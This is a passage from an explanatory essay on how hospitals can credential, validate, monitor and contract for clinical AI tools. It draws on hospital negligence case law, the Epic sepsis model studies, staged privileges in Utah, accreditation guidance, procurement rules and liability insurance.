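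In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered how a hospital had chosen a surgeon. Lester Salinsky applied to Misericordia, in Milwaukee, in 1973 for orthopedic privileges, meaning permission to perform orthopedic surgery there. He wrote that no hospital had ever restricted his privileges, and he left the questions about malpractice insurance blank. Misericordia contacted none of his references. Another hospital on his form had withdrawn his permission to do hip surgery two months earlier, and two others had no record of him. In 1975 he damaged a nerve and an artery while trying to remove a broken pin from James Johnson's hip, permanently paralyzing Johnson's thigh muscles. The jury put 80% of the fault on the hospital.

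Because Salinsky was an independent contractor, Johnson relied on the hospital's breach of its own duty rather than on vicarious liability. Lawyers call this corporate negligence, or negligent selection when the fault lies in the choice of doctor. The court treated the hospital as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking as carefully as the average hospital, so Johnson did not have to prove that it knew Salinsky was incompetent. At a minimum, the hospital should have verified his training, confirmed his license, spoken to surgeons he had not named, and asked about lawsuits and lost privileges. The board could delegate this work to a committee of doctors, but it remained responsible for appointing only qualified people and reviewing them periodically. Wisconsin still has a standard jury instruction on this duty, *Duty of Hospital* (2024).

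A hospital that makes these checks is not liable merely because the doctor later makes a mistake. Even a hospital that skips them may escape liability. In a Michigan case that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin discussed, a hospital had not checked a doctor's references, but a proper check would have shown that the doctor was qualified, so the omission had not caused the injury. Similarly, a patient injured after a hospital deployed an untested AI tool would have to show that testing would have led the hospital to reject the tool or use it differently.

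### The same steps for an AI tool

Salinsky's career shows how finely a hospital can adjust a doctor's privileges. One Milwaukee hospital allowed him to do only simple procedures, such as setting uncomplicated fractures. Another suspended his hip surgery privileges after a report of bad practices and asked three orthopedic surgeons to review his cases. It then withdrew those privileges and required him to consult a colleague before any open operation. A hospital can limit an AI tool in similar ways.

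| Step for a doctor | Step for an AI tool | What the hospital needs | What should stop the tool going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify training, license and references | Check the evidence | Test results by type of patient and hospital, regulatory status, other buyers' experience | No evidence from similar hospitals and no way to get it |
| No close equivalent | Local validation on past patients | Records that show what each patient turned out to have | More missed cases than the hospital decided in advance to accept |
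| Define privileges | Define permitted uses | A list of wards, patients, alert thresholds, software version and minimum staffing | A request to use the tool outside the list |
| Supervise the first cases | Silent trial, then staged release | Live outputs that staff cannot see, then staff responses on one ward | Worse results than on past records, or alerts that staff cannot answer |
| Review periodically | Monitor for drift | Regular counts of missed cases and false alarms | Counts beyond a set limit, or an update from the developer |
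| Suspend or withdraw privileges | Switch off the tool or restore an earlier version | A plan for working without it | A new problem after a suspended tool returns |

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients' data, but staff do not see its output. The hospital can then find problems that may not show up in old records, such as blood results that reach the tool hours late, without exposing patients to the tool's mistakes. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the tool, so the hospital also needs a staged release, starting with one ward or a few users.

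A committee of doctors, nurses, data specialists and safety staff should make these decisions, with authority from the board. The managers who want the tool should not approve it alone. Salinsky's own signature appeared in the approval section of his application, and a hospital makes a similar mistake if it relies only on the seller's accuracy figures. The committee should also set its limits before seeing any results, because people who have already paid for a tool can find reasons to accept almost any result.

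AI tools differ from doctors in ways that call for closer monitoring. An update can replace a tool's model between one shift and the next, whereas a surgeon's skill rarely changes that quickly. The committee should therefore approve a particular version and require at least a short silent trial of any major update. A tool may also produce a confident score for a patient unlike any in its training data, whereas a surgeon can recognize an unfamiliar case and ask for help.

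Suspending a tool is simpler than suspending a doctor in one respect, because no hearing is required. But a hospital may come to depend on a tool too heavily to turn it off. After the hospital in the ward case cut the night shift to two nurses, it could not safely switch off the alerts without finding a third.

American hospitals can also look up a doctor's history. Since 1990 a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, has recorded malpractice payments and lost privileges, and hospitals must consult it before appointing a doctor. No comparable database lists the AI tools that other hospitals have restricted or switched off. The patient-safety organization ECRI took a step toward one in August 2026 by opening its reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

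### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have no close equivalent of local validation for doctors because they assume that a surgeon who is competent at one hospital will be competent at another. Epic's sepsis model shows why they should not assume the same about AI. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a large test of its accuracy.

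In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test. They ran the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, so it could have helped clinicians in about 7% of sepsis cases.

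The team also measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. If that was right, hospitals that had used it without tuning were using it incorrectly.

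Part of the shortfall may have come from contextual bias. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested the model in nine hospitals in a single network. On the same measure, its results ranged from 55% to 73%, and it did worse in hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A network-wide average would have hidden the hospitals where the model was little better than guessing.

The model also drifted. When Covid-19 reached American hospitals in spring 2020, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 hospitals. The committee that oversaw clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off. It could do so without knowing how the model worked, because it could see from the rise in alerts that something had changed.

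Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later Michigan study shows that even local testing can mislead. The original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% when they stopped counting at the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors usually order when they already suspect an infection. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act, when a warning was least useful. A hospital testing a model should count only the warnings that arrive early enough to change a patient's care.

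### Vetting the deterioration tool

In the ward case, the evidence check would have shown that the company trained its tool on records from large city hospitals. That would have made local validation essential, though it would not have been a reason to reject the tool. Suppose the regional hospital had run the tool on last year's 10,000 admissions, 200 of which involved sepsis.

| Alert threshold | Patients flagged | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
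|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,000 | 140 | 60 | 1,860 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 900 |

Raising the threshold to 70 would cut false alarms by just over half, from about five a day to between two and three, but the tool would also miss 40 more cases of sepsis a year. Managers could reasonably disagree about whether fewer false alarms would justify the missed cases, but after this test they would know about both effects before making the change.

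The committee could then have approved the tool for specified wards, at a threshold of 60, with three nurses on the surgical night shift doing their usual rounds. Any change to these conditions would have needed fresh approval, so managers would have had to bring the committee their plans to raise the threshold and cut the shift. The committee might have kept the threshold and looked for another way to reduce the nurses' workload, such as sending scores between 60 and 70 to one senior nurse for the whole hospital, who would have seen the patient's score of 64.

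The approval should also have stated when the hospital would suspend the tool. The committee might have required a review if the tool missed more than eight sepsis cases in a month, since the committee could expect about five misses at a threshold of 60. To apply this rule, it would have needed to count all sepsis cases, including those that never set off an alert. Reviewing only the alerts would have revealed false alarms but not patients like the one on the surgical ward.

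### Staged privileges in Utah

Utah is applying a similar idea to an AI that prescribes. The state approved a pilot that began on October 5, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can prescribe only a short list of topical treatments, much as a hospital might limit a new surgeon to simple operations. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

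The first stage can stop an error before it reaches the patient, while the later stages can only find it afterward. The number of cases reviewed also limits what each stage can prove. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none among 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those rates might be acceptable for acne creams but not for a sepsis alarm. Weekly samples can also miss errors, because if the AI got one prescription in 20 wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors in more than a third of weeks.

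A hospital that copied this scheme should make each stage depend on the tool's results as well as the number of patients, so that a tool that made many errors among its first 100 patients would not move on. The hospital should also return a tool to an earlier stage after a major update.

The AMA issued a governance framework in October 2026 for AI agents, systems that act over many steps with little human approval. The framework is separate from the AMA's liability proposals. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework uses four questions to guide decisions about liability and licensure.

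The principle in Bruce's headline fits staged privileges well, but a hospital would need to define an agent's privileges by action as well as by type of patient. It might first let an agent draft an order for a blood test, then let it place the order once a clinician approves, and only later let it order routine tests alone. Good drafts alone would not justify the last step, because a clinician who reads each draft may correct small mistakes without recording them, and similar mistakes would reach patients once the agent acted alone.

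### Whether a hospital "hires" an AI tool

A patient's lawyer could argue that adopting an AI tool is as much like hiring staff as buying equipment, so the duty in *Johnson* should apply. The tool does work that clinicians used to do, and its performance depends partly on how it fits into the staff's work. On this view, the hospital should find out what errors the tool has made, who has certified it and how rigorously, and repeat the review periodically.

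Courts may be reluctant to treat software as a member of staff. They may also doubt that a hospital has to supervise each AI recommendation as it appears, since American courts rarely require such supervision even for doctors. But a patient could still argue in an ordinary negligence claim that the hospital should have tested the tool, without comparing its adoption to hiring a doctor.

It is harder to say how much testing a court should require. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a patient had received jaw implants containing Teflon, which allegedly wore down and damaged the bone. The manufacturer was bankrupt, so the patient sued the hospital for failing to investigate the implants' safety. The Court of Appeals of New Mexico refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a poor design. It worried that strict liability would turn each hospital into a "mini-FDA" that repeated,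 at great expense, the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Each hospital would also have far fewer patients to learn from, so it might reject a safe product by chance.

The Court of Appeals of New Mexico did not decide whether the hospital had been negligent, because the record held too little evidence to determine whether a hospital should do its own research, read other people's, or monitor its own patients. It sent the claim back to the lower court, noting that a duty to investigate would be unwise if it cost a lot and added little to safety.

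The concern about duplication is weaker for AI. An implant wears in much the same way at every hospital, so national data are more informative than one hospital's records. A deterioration tool's error rate depends on the hospital's patients, threshold and staffing, which a national regulator does not see. The FDA also leaves many AI tools unreviewed. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) attributes this partly to the agency's decision to focus on automated tools that work without a physician. Hospitals also usually choose their own AI tools, whereas in *Parker* the surgeon had chosen the implant.

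Small numbers are still a concern. With 200 sepsis cases, the regional hospital could estimate the share its tool catches to within about seven percentage points. If the surgical ward had only 12 cases and the tool caught eight, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%, a range too wide for the ward to tell a good tool from a poor one.

It would also be wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat every test. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies instead of assessing each doctor from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. If one did, it could examine a tool's design and test it on large, varied groups of patients. Each hospital would then need to check only what depends on its own patients and routines. Until then, a hospital that buys an unreviewed tool has to do more of the vetting itself or accept more risk.

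### What hospitals do now

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* covers most of the steps in credentialing a doctor. Before buying a tool, hospitals should ask how the developer tested it, how it checked for bias, and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Hospitals can make the answers enforceable by writing them into the contract. They should also name a technical expert to lead their use of AI, and keep the board informed about results and possible harm.

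Monitoring should be most frequent for tools that influence clinical decisions. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to arrange for developers to notify them of updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check. They also encourage hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organization, which can look for patterns across hospitals. Confidentiality should encourage reporting, but a hospital considering a tool would still need to know which product was involved in a reported event.

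Hospitals need accreditation to bill many insurers, but accreditation has not required them to follow the guidance. Palmieri and colleagues think the guidance could still affect lawsuits, because courts look to respected organizations when they decide what reasonable care requires. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for testing the tool. A hospital that could not afford to follow it would be in a difficult position, although a court might consider its limited resources.

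In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organization can apply and that the program does not validate individual products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the program assesses only whether an organization has sound procedures, not particular uses of AI. CHAI published detailed playbooks on those procedures at about the same time, including how to run an oversight committee and supervise suppliers.

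Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. Its announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission reviewed, such as governance, monitoring and staff training, but gives no figures for how well the network's AI tools perform. Such a certificate can give patients some comfort, but it does not show whether a particular sepsis alarm works well, just as a finding that a hospital has a good credentialing committee does not show whether a particular surgeon is skilled.

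National surveys suggest that most American hospitals that use AI test it to some extent. Paige Nong and others, cited by Palmieri and colleagues, found from a 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals using AI or other predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias in this way. In federal figures for 2024, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% checked its performance after introducing it. Some of the increase may reflect differences in what the researchers counted as an evaluation. A hospital that tested one tool once could also give the same answer as one that tests every tool monthly.

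### Small and large hospitals

The work is expensive, and much of the cost is the same however many patients a hospital treats. In 2017, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University estimated that bringing one tool for predicting kidney disease into use there had cost almost $220,000. Spread over a year's patients, that would be about $11 each at a hospital that treats 20,000 and about $110 each at one that treats 2,000.

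Besides money, hospitals need time, usable data and skilled staff to audit AI tools. A Stanford team audited two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, checking how accurate they were and whether they worked equally well for different groups. The audit took 115 hours of staff time, which a large hospital could easily spare, but the team needed eight to ten months to complete it. The most common barriers to routine audits were poor records of patients' race and ethnicity and difficulty getting access to data. A small hospital may have nobody who can do this work.

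Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues, who expect these hospitals to buy ready-made tools and trust the developer's assurances. In Nong's research, hospitals were more likely to test AI on their own data if they had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. The hospitals least able to test a tool may also have the greatest need to test it, because developers often train their models on data from large academic centers.

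The Joint Commission designed its certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). But its first recipient was a large network that had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). Small hospitals may need to share the work of evaluating AI tools. Ten similar hospitals with 20 sepsis cases each could pool their results and learn as much about a tool's overall accuracy as one hospital with 200 cases. They would still need to look for hospitals where the tool did unusually badly, as the Epic model did in parts of Lyons's network.

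CHAI has also proposed a network of private laboratories that would test AI tools for hospitals. The Biden administration supported the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics worry that a body with many industry members could favor the largest developers. The joint guidance lets hospitals use the developer's monitoring services, which may be the only affordable option for some. A small hospital that does this should at least keep its own count of the cases the tool misses, because the developer has a commercial interest in good results.

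A hospital that can do none of this can still limit the tool's privileges. The regional hospital could have used the deterioration tool as an extra check while keeping three nurses on the ward and their normal rounds. That would have saved less money but reduced the harm from the tool's mistakes.

### Whether vetting prevents injuries

No published study appears to have compared injuries at hospitals that vet AI tools closely with those at similar hospitals that do not. The nearest evidence comes from well-run AI programs. Kaiser Permanente introduced an alarm for deteriorating patients at 19 hospitals in northern California one after another, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those still waiting. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted the ward when a patient needed attention. In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported that patients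 whose scores reached the alert threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the program was running.

Kaiser's results show that a carefully introduced alarm can help patients, but not how much of the benefit came from vetting rather than from the model or the extra nurses. Research on hospital accreditation also gives reason to be cautious about certificates. A 2018 study of about 4,400 American hospitals found 30-day death rates for medical patients of 10.2% at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals inspected by state agencies instead. The researchers did not count this difference as statistically significant, and death rates after surgery were the same in both groups.

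A health system could test vetting the way Kaiser tested its alarm, by introducing local validation and monthly error counts at one hospital after another. Researchers would have to measure harm from patients' records rather than incident reports, because hospitals that look for AI errors will find more of them, and a successful program could then seem to make care more dangerous.

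## Purchasing duties, contracts and insurance

To vet an AI tool, a hospital needs information that the developer holds, and it has the most power to get it before signing the contract. The developer still wants the sale, and the hospital can choose another tool or keep its present routine. A year later, the hospital may have connected the tool to its records, trained its staff and cut a nurse from the night shift. If switching would then cost $300,000, the developer can refuse requests that it would have granted to win the sale.

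Some AI systems never pass through a purchasing office. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that AI also arrived through free trials, purchases too small for formal review, and updates to software the city already used. An organization can guard against surprise updates by requiring in every software contract that new AI features stay off until it approves them.

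The law sometimes requires vendors to give buyers information that they would otherwise have to negotiate for. The AMA describes federal rules that require developers of electronic health records to tell physicians and other users certain facts about the AI in their products. In December 2025, however, the US health department proposed dropping much of that requirement. Where no such rule applies, a hospital can count only on the information its contract requires the vendor to provide.

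### What to get in writing

| Term | What the regional hospital could ask for | What it could not do later without the term |
|---|---|---|
| Test results by group | Error rates for small hospitals and for different kinds of patient | Judge whether the tool suits its patients, or warn staff where it is weak |
| Notice of model changes | Thirty days' warning of each new version, and the right to keep the old one meanwhile | Retest the tool before a new version reaches patients |
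| Access to logs | Every score, including those below the threshold, with the time and software version | Investigate an injury and explain it to the patient |
| Audit rights | Permission for the hospital or an outside expert to test the tool and inspect the developer's records | Check the developer's claims |
| Incident notice | Prompt word of serious errors at other hospitals | Protect its patients from a fault the developer already knows about |
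| Right to suspend | Power to switch the tool off at once, without penalty | Act on bad monitoring results |
| Exit | Its data and logs in a usable format, and help with moving to another system | Withdraw the tool for good and still keep the evidence |
| Indemnity clause | The developer's promise to cover claims caused by faults in its tool | Pay a large claim for a fault it could not have found, if its own funds are small |

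An overall accuracy figure can hide the result a buyer needs. A tool that catches 83% of sepsis cases in large city hospitals and 53% in small ones would average 80% if nine-tenths of the test cases came from the large ones. Missing figures can also stop users from meeting their legal duties. The AMA notes that a federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A small clinic without results for each patient group has little evidence for identifying that harm.

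Thirty days' notice of an update may be too short for a useful test. The regional hospital sees about 200 sepsis cases a year, so a month-long silent trial would include about 16, enough to reveal only a severe drop in performance. The hospital could also ask the developer to run each new version on the hospital's past records before releasing it.

The hospital should keep its own copy of the logs, because the developer may be its opponent in a later lawsuit. The price of access also matters. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu allowed it 720 requests a year for detailed Horizon transaction data and charged for more, which gave the Post Office a reason to ration the evidence that subpostmasters needed.

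When a model is opaque, permission to run test cases on it is more useful to a buyer than permission to read its code. The buyer should also reject any clause that forbids sharing the test results, since other hospitals could learn from them. Payment terms can affect whether a hospital uses its right to suspend the tool, because managers have a reason to leave it on if the hospital must pay the full fee while it is off.

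A developer may refuse some of these requests, and the hospital should keep the refusal on file. Under Price and Cohen's proposal, a developer that withheld information the hospital needed would take on the liability.

### How contracts move the cost

An indemnity clause decides which company finally pays, but it does not stop a patient from suing either one. Developers often offer only narrow indemnities. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have promised to defend many business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, but such promises do not cover a claim from a patient who loses kidney function. Health-care vendors may resist broader promises, especially if they use one client's data to improve models for others, according to *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The firm advises buyers to have the clause expressly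 cover claims about algorithmic bias.

Liability caps can remove most of an indemnity's value. TermScout, a company that analyzes contracts, reported through Stanford's CodeX center in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. Many caps equal one year's fees. If the regional hospital pays $80,000 a year for its tool and settles the patient's claim for $600,000, such a cap would leave the hospital to cover at least $520,000, even if the tool alone had caused the injury. Many indemnities also lapse if the customer doesn't follow the developer's instructions, as happened when the hospital raised the threshold above the recommended 60.

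Other clauses shift responsibility to the clinician. KevinMD's opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that a vendor could reasonably disclaim all liability when its software only scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. The piece urges investors to ask each company how it divides liability with the prescribing clinician, because a founder who can answer has thought about how the product might fail.

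### The Alabama heart-screening case

The heart-screening case mentioned earlier began in August 2015, when Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, for an evaluation. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. The clinic used a screening program licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran a series of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labeled each result normal or abnormal.

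The software put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him at a follow-up visit that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an inherited heart condition.

The license was only one of the reasons the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability in the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), although Bettelheim attributes the outcome to it. The license gave the clinic "final decision-making authority" over patient care, so the court concluded that HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its protocols, the rules that sorted normal results from abnormal ones. Sampson's widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence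 of one.

Her own cardiology expert declined to criticize the company, testifying that HeartWise had built the program for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. The court added that the mistakes she did allege, such as failing to diagnose the condition, concerned medical care. A state malpractice law governs such claims, and both sides agreed that the law did not apply to HeartWise.

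The ruling therefore does not protect a developer whose software is wrong. But a similar license could give more protection in practice when the software is opaque. An expert can find a bad cutoff by reading a written protocol, but a machine-learning model has no list of rules to read. A patient would have to show from test results that the model was inaccurate, and the developer or the deployer usually holds those results.

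HeartWise was less cautious in its marketing than in its license, promising in a brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The Alabama Supreme Court sent the fraud claim against HeartWise back to the trial court because it found enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website, although one justice disagreed. The court also sent back the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, because the defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss those claims. The ruling therefore does not settle how closely a doctor must check such a report.

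Sampson had not signed the license, but it helped determine what the company owed him. A hospital that accepts a clause leaving every decision to the clinician may be creating evidence against its own staff. A better contract would state what the tool can reliably do, for which patients, and which checks the hospital expects staff to make.

Bruce reports that the AMA's October framework targets contract terms that shift risk. According to Vaidya, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In one AMA example reported by Bettelheim, AI makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify it.

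Developers can fairly object to paying for every injury, since they do not examine patients and cannot stop a hospital from changing a threshold. A better clause would have the developer pay for injuries caused by faults in the tool or by risks it failed to disclose, and the hospital pay for those caused by its own settings, staffing and unapproved uses. In the ward case, the hospital would pay for harm caused by the raised threshold, and the developer would contribute if it had known that the tool scored patients too low in small hospitals.

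### Buyers with little bargaining power

In 2024, Mello and Guha advised hospitals to bargain hard while developers were still eager for customers. That advice suits a large hospital buying from a start-up, but a small hospital that wants a leading general-purpose model may have to accept the seller's standard terms.

Even large health systems are struggling to agree on terms for AI agents. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI developers over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. In most states, Anderson said, the health-care provider is still liable, so a developer loses little by waiting.

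Small buyers can negotiate together. Most American hospitals already buy supplies through group purchasing organizations, which could obtain the same logs, notices and indemnities for hundreds of members. The group could also pay for one expert review of the contract, which a 40-bed hospital might not be able to afford on its own.

### Public purchasing rules

Governments can set terms by rule. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025 that cover most federal AI outside national security systems. M-25-21, which governs use, applies its strictest duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to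 appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using a system that falls short, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

M-25-21 requires an agency that cannot see an AI system's code, model or data to test the system in another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the outputs.

M-25-22 governs purchases made through solicitations issued since autumn 2025. An agency must bar the vendor from training public or commercial models on the government's nonpublic data without consent. It must also guard against becoming dependent on one vendor, and secure the terms it needs to meet its duties under M-25-21. The memoranda bind agencies directly but bind vendors only through their contracts with agencies.

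A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. Contracts must require models to meet the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and agencies must obtain basic documents, including the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model. Those documents describe the model in general, so an agency still has to find out how often the model errs on the agency's own cases.

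Early reviews suggest that agencies have not fully organized themselves to use these powers. A contract clause requiring incident notices helps little if nobody at the agency is assigned to read the notices. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four large agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported in January 2026 that the department's health system had no formal way to identify, track and resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools that clinicians were using.

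The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement are voluntary. They grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its suppliers. The European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to provide technical documentation, build in logging, accept audits and help the public body explain individual decisions to the people affected. A supplier of an opaque model may be unable to give meaningful help with those explanations.

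The EU clauses also leave out liability, payment and intellectual property, so a town council still has to negotiate who pays for an injury. No published study appears to have measured how many public bodies use the clauses or whether suppliers comply.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is mandatory for most federal departments. A department must complete and publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. When a department buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to access and test every released version if an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to authorize outsiders to do the same. A claimant who lost a benefit could therefore ask a court to examine the version used in the decision.

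Departments seem to comply unevenly with the publication rule. In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues listed 303 automated tools in the Canadian government, when departments had published only 18 impact assessments. The number of breaches is smaller than this gap, because many of the tools do not make decisions about individuals and some are older than the directive.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

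Buyers usually seek assurances from the seller, but sellers may also seek them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted the US Defense Department to agree not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

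The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government can argue that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. But a developer may know that its model is unreliable for a particular use, and a limit in the contract is one of the few ways it can act on that knowledge after the sale. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a clause that would let agencies use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose.

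A buyer that insists on unlimited use strengthens the case for holding it accountable for the results. That accountability may be hard to enforce against the military, because American law bars most damages claims against the government over combat operations. A limit in the contract would at least have given Anthropic a way to object.

### Models with no vendor to sign

Anyone can download models such as Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1 and run them without negotiating with the developer. Many come under the MIT or Apache 2.0 license, which provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for harm as far as the law allows. The deployer gets no indemnity. It also gets no incident notices, because the developer does not know who is using the model.

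A downloaded model gives the deployer more control than most contracts would. The deployer can keep one version unchanged for years, record every input and output, run as many tests as it likes and switch the model off at any time. But it cannot find out what data the developer used unless the developer has published this, and access to the model's internal numbers does not make its outputs explainable.

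The deployer of a free, openly licensed model has nobody to share the cost of an injury with, so it needs to do more testing of its own. It can buy some protection from a company that hosts or supports the model. The Apache license expressly allows anyone who redistributes the software to charge for a warranty or indemnity, as long as they offer it on their own behalf. Purchasing rules may miss these models because employees can install them without spending anything. An organization therefore needs to require approval before anyone uses a model, even a free one.

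### What business insurance covers

An indemnity is useful only if the company that gave it can pay, which often depends on insurance. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so an injury involving it might be covered like any other. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some have begun to remove it. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion covering almost any claim involving AI, for use in several kinds of management and professional liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

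Whether a party is covered depends on the policy's wording. The deterioration tool calculates a score and generates no text or images, so an exclusion limited to generative AI would probably not apply to it, but a broad exclusion like Berkley's would. A hospital usually carries separate professional liability insurance for injuries to patients, and needs to check that policy too. It should also ask for proof that the developer's insurance covers AI, because a small company with an excluded risk could go bankrupt before it paid anything. The compulsory insurance that the AMA wants for AI companies would help, provided the law also specified what the policies must cover.

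Insurers set premiums mainly by multiplying the likely number of claims by their likely cost, then adding their own expenses and a margin for uncertainty. Most injuries, however, never become claims. If a careless change to a tool injured 40 patients a year, each at a cost of $600,000, the harm would total $24 million. If only 2% of those patients sued and won, the insurer would expect to pay $480,000, and the hospital's premium would reflect only a small fraction of the harm it was causing.

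### Developers that accept liability

A few developers have agreed to accept liability for their systems' errors. Digital Diagnostics does so when clinics use its system, now called LumineticsCore, as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. The system examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. In the trial behind the authorization, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues found that it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

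Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has also obtained malpractice insurance. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would give the insurer and the state some evidence of how often the system erred. Anderson told Tanner that the insurance policy might be a sign that more technology companies will accept shared liability, particularly for partly autonomous uses, and that Utah was considering such an arrangement.

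These systems do narrow jobs, which makes their errors easier to measure. They also work, at least part of the time, without a clinician checking each output, so the developer has no clinician to name as the final decision-maker. The developer of an assistive tool can name one, even if that clinician can rarely detect the tool's mistakes. Adding a nominal human reviewer may therefore let the developer avoid liability without making patients safer. A buyer can test a seller's confidence in a tool by asking what it would charge to accept liability for the tool's errors.

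### Whether insurers can judge opaque systems

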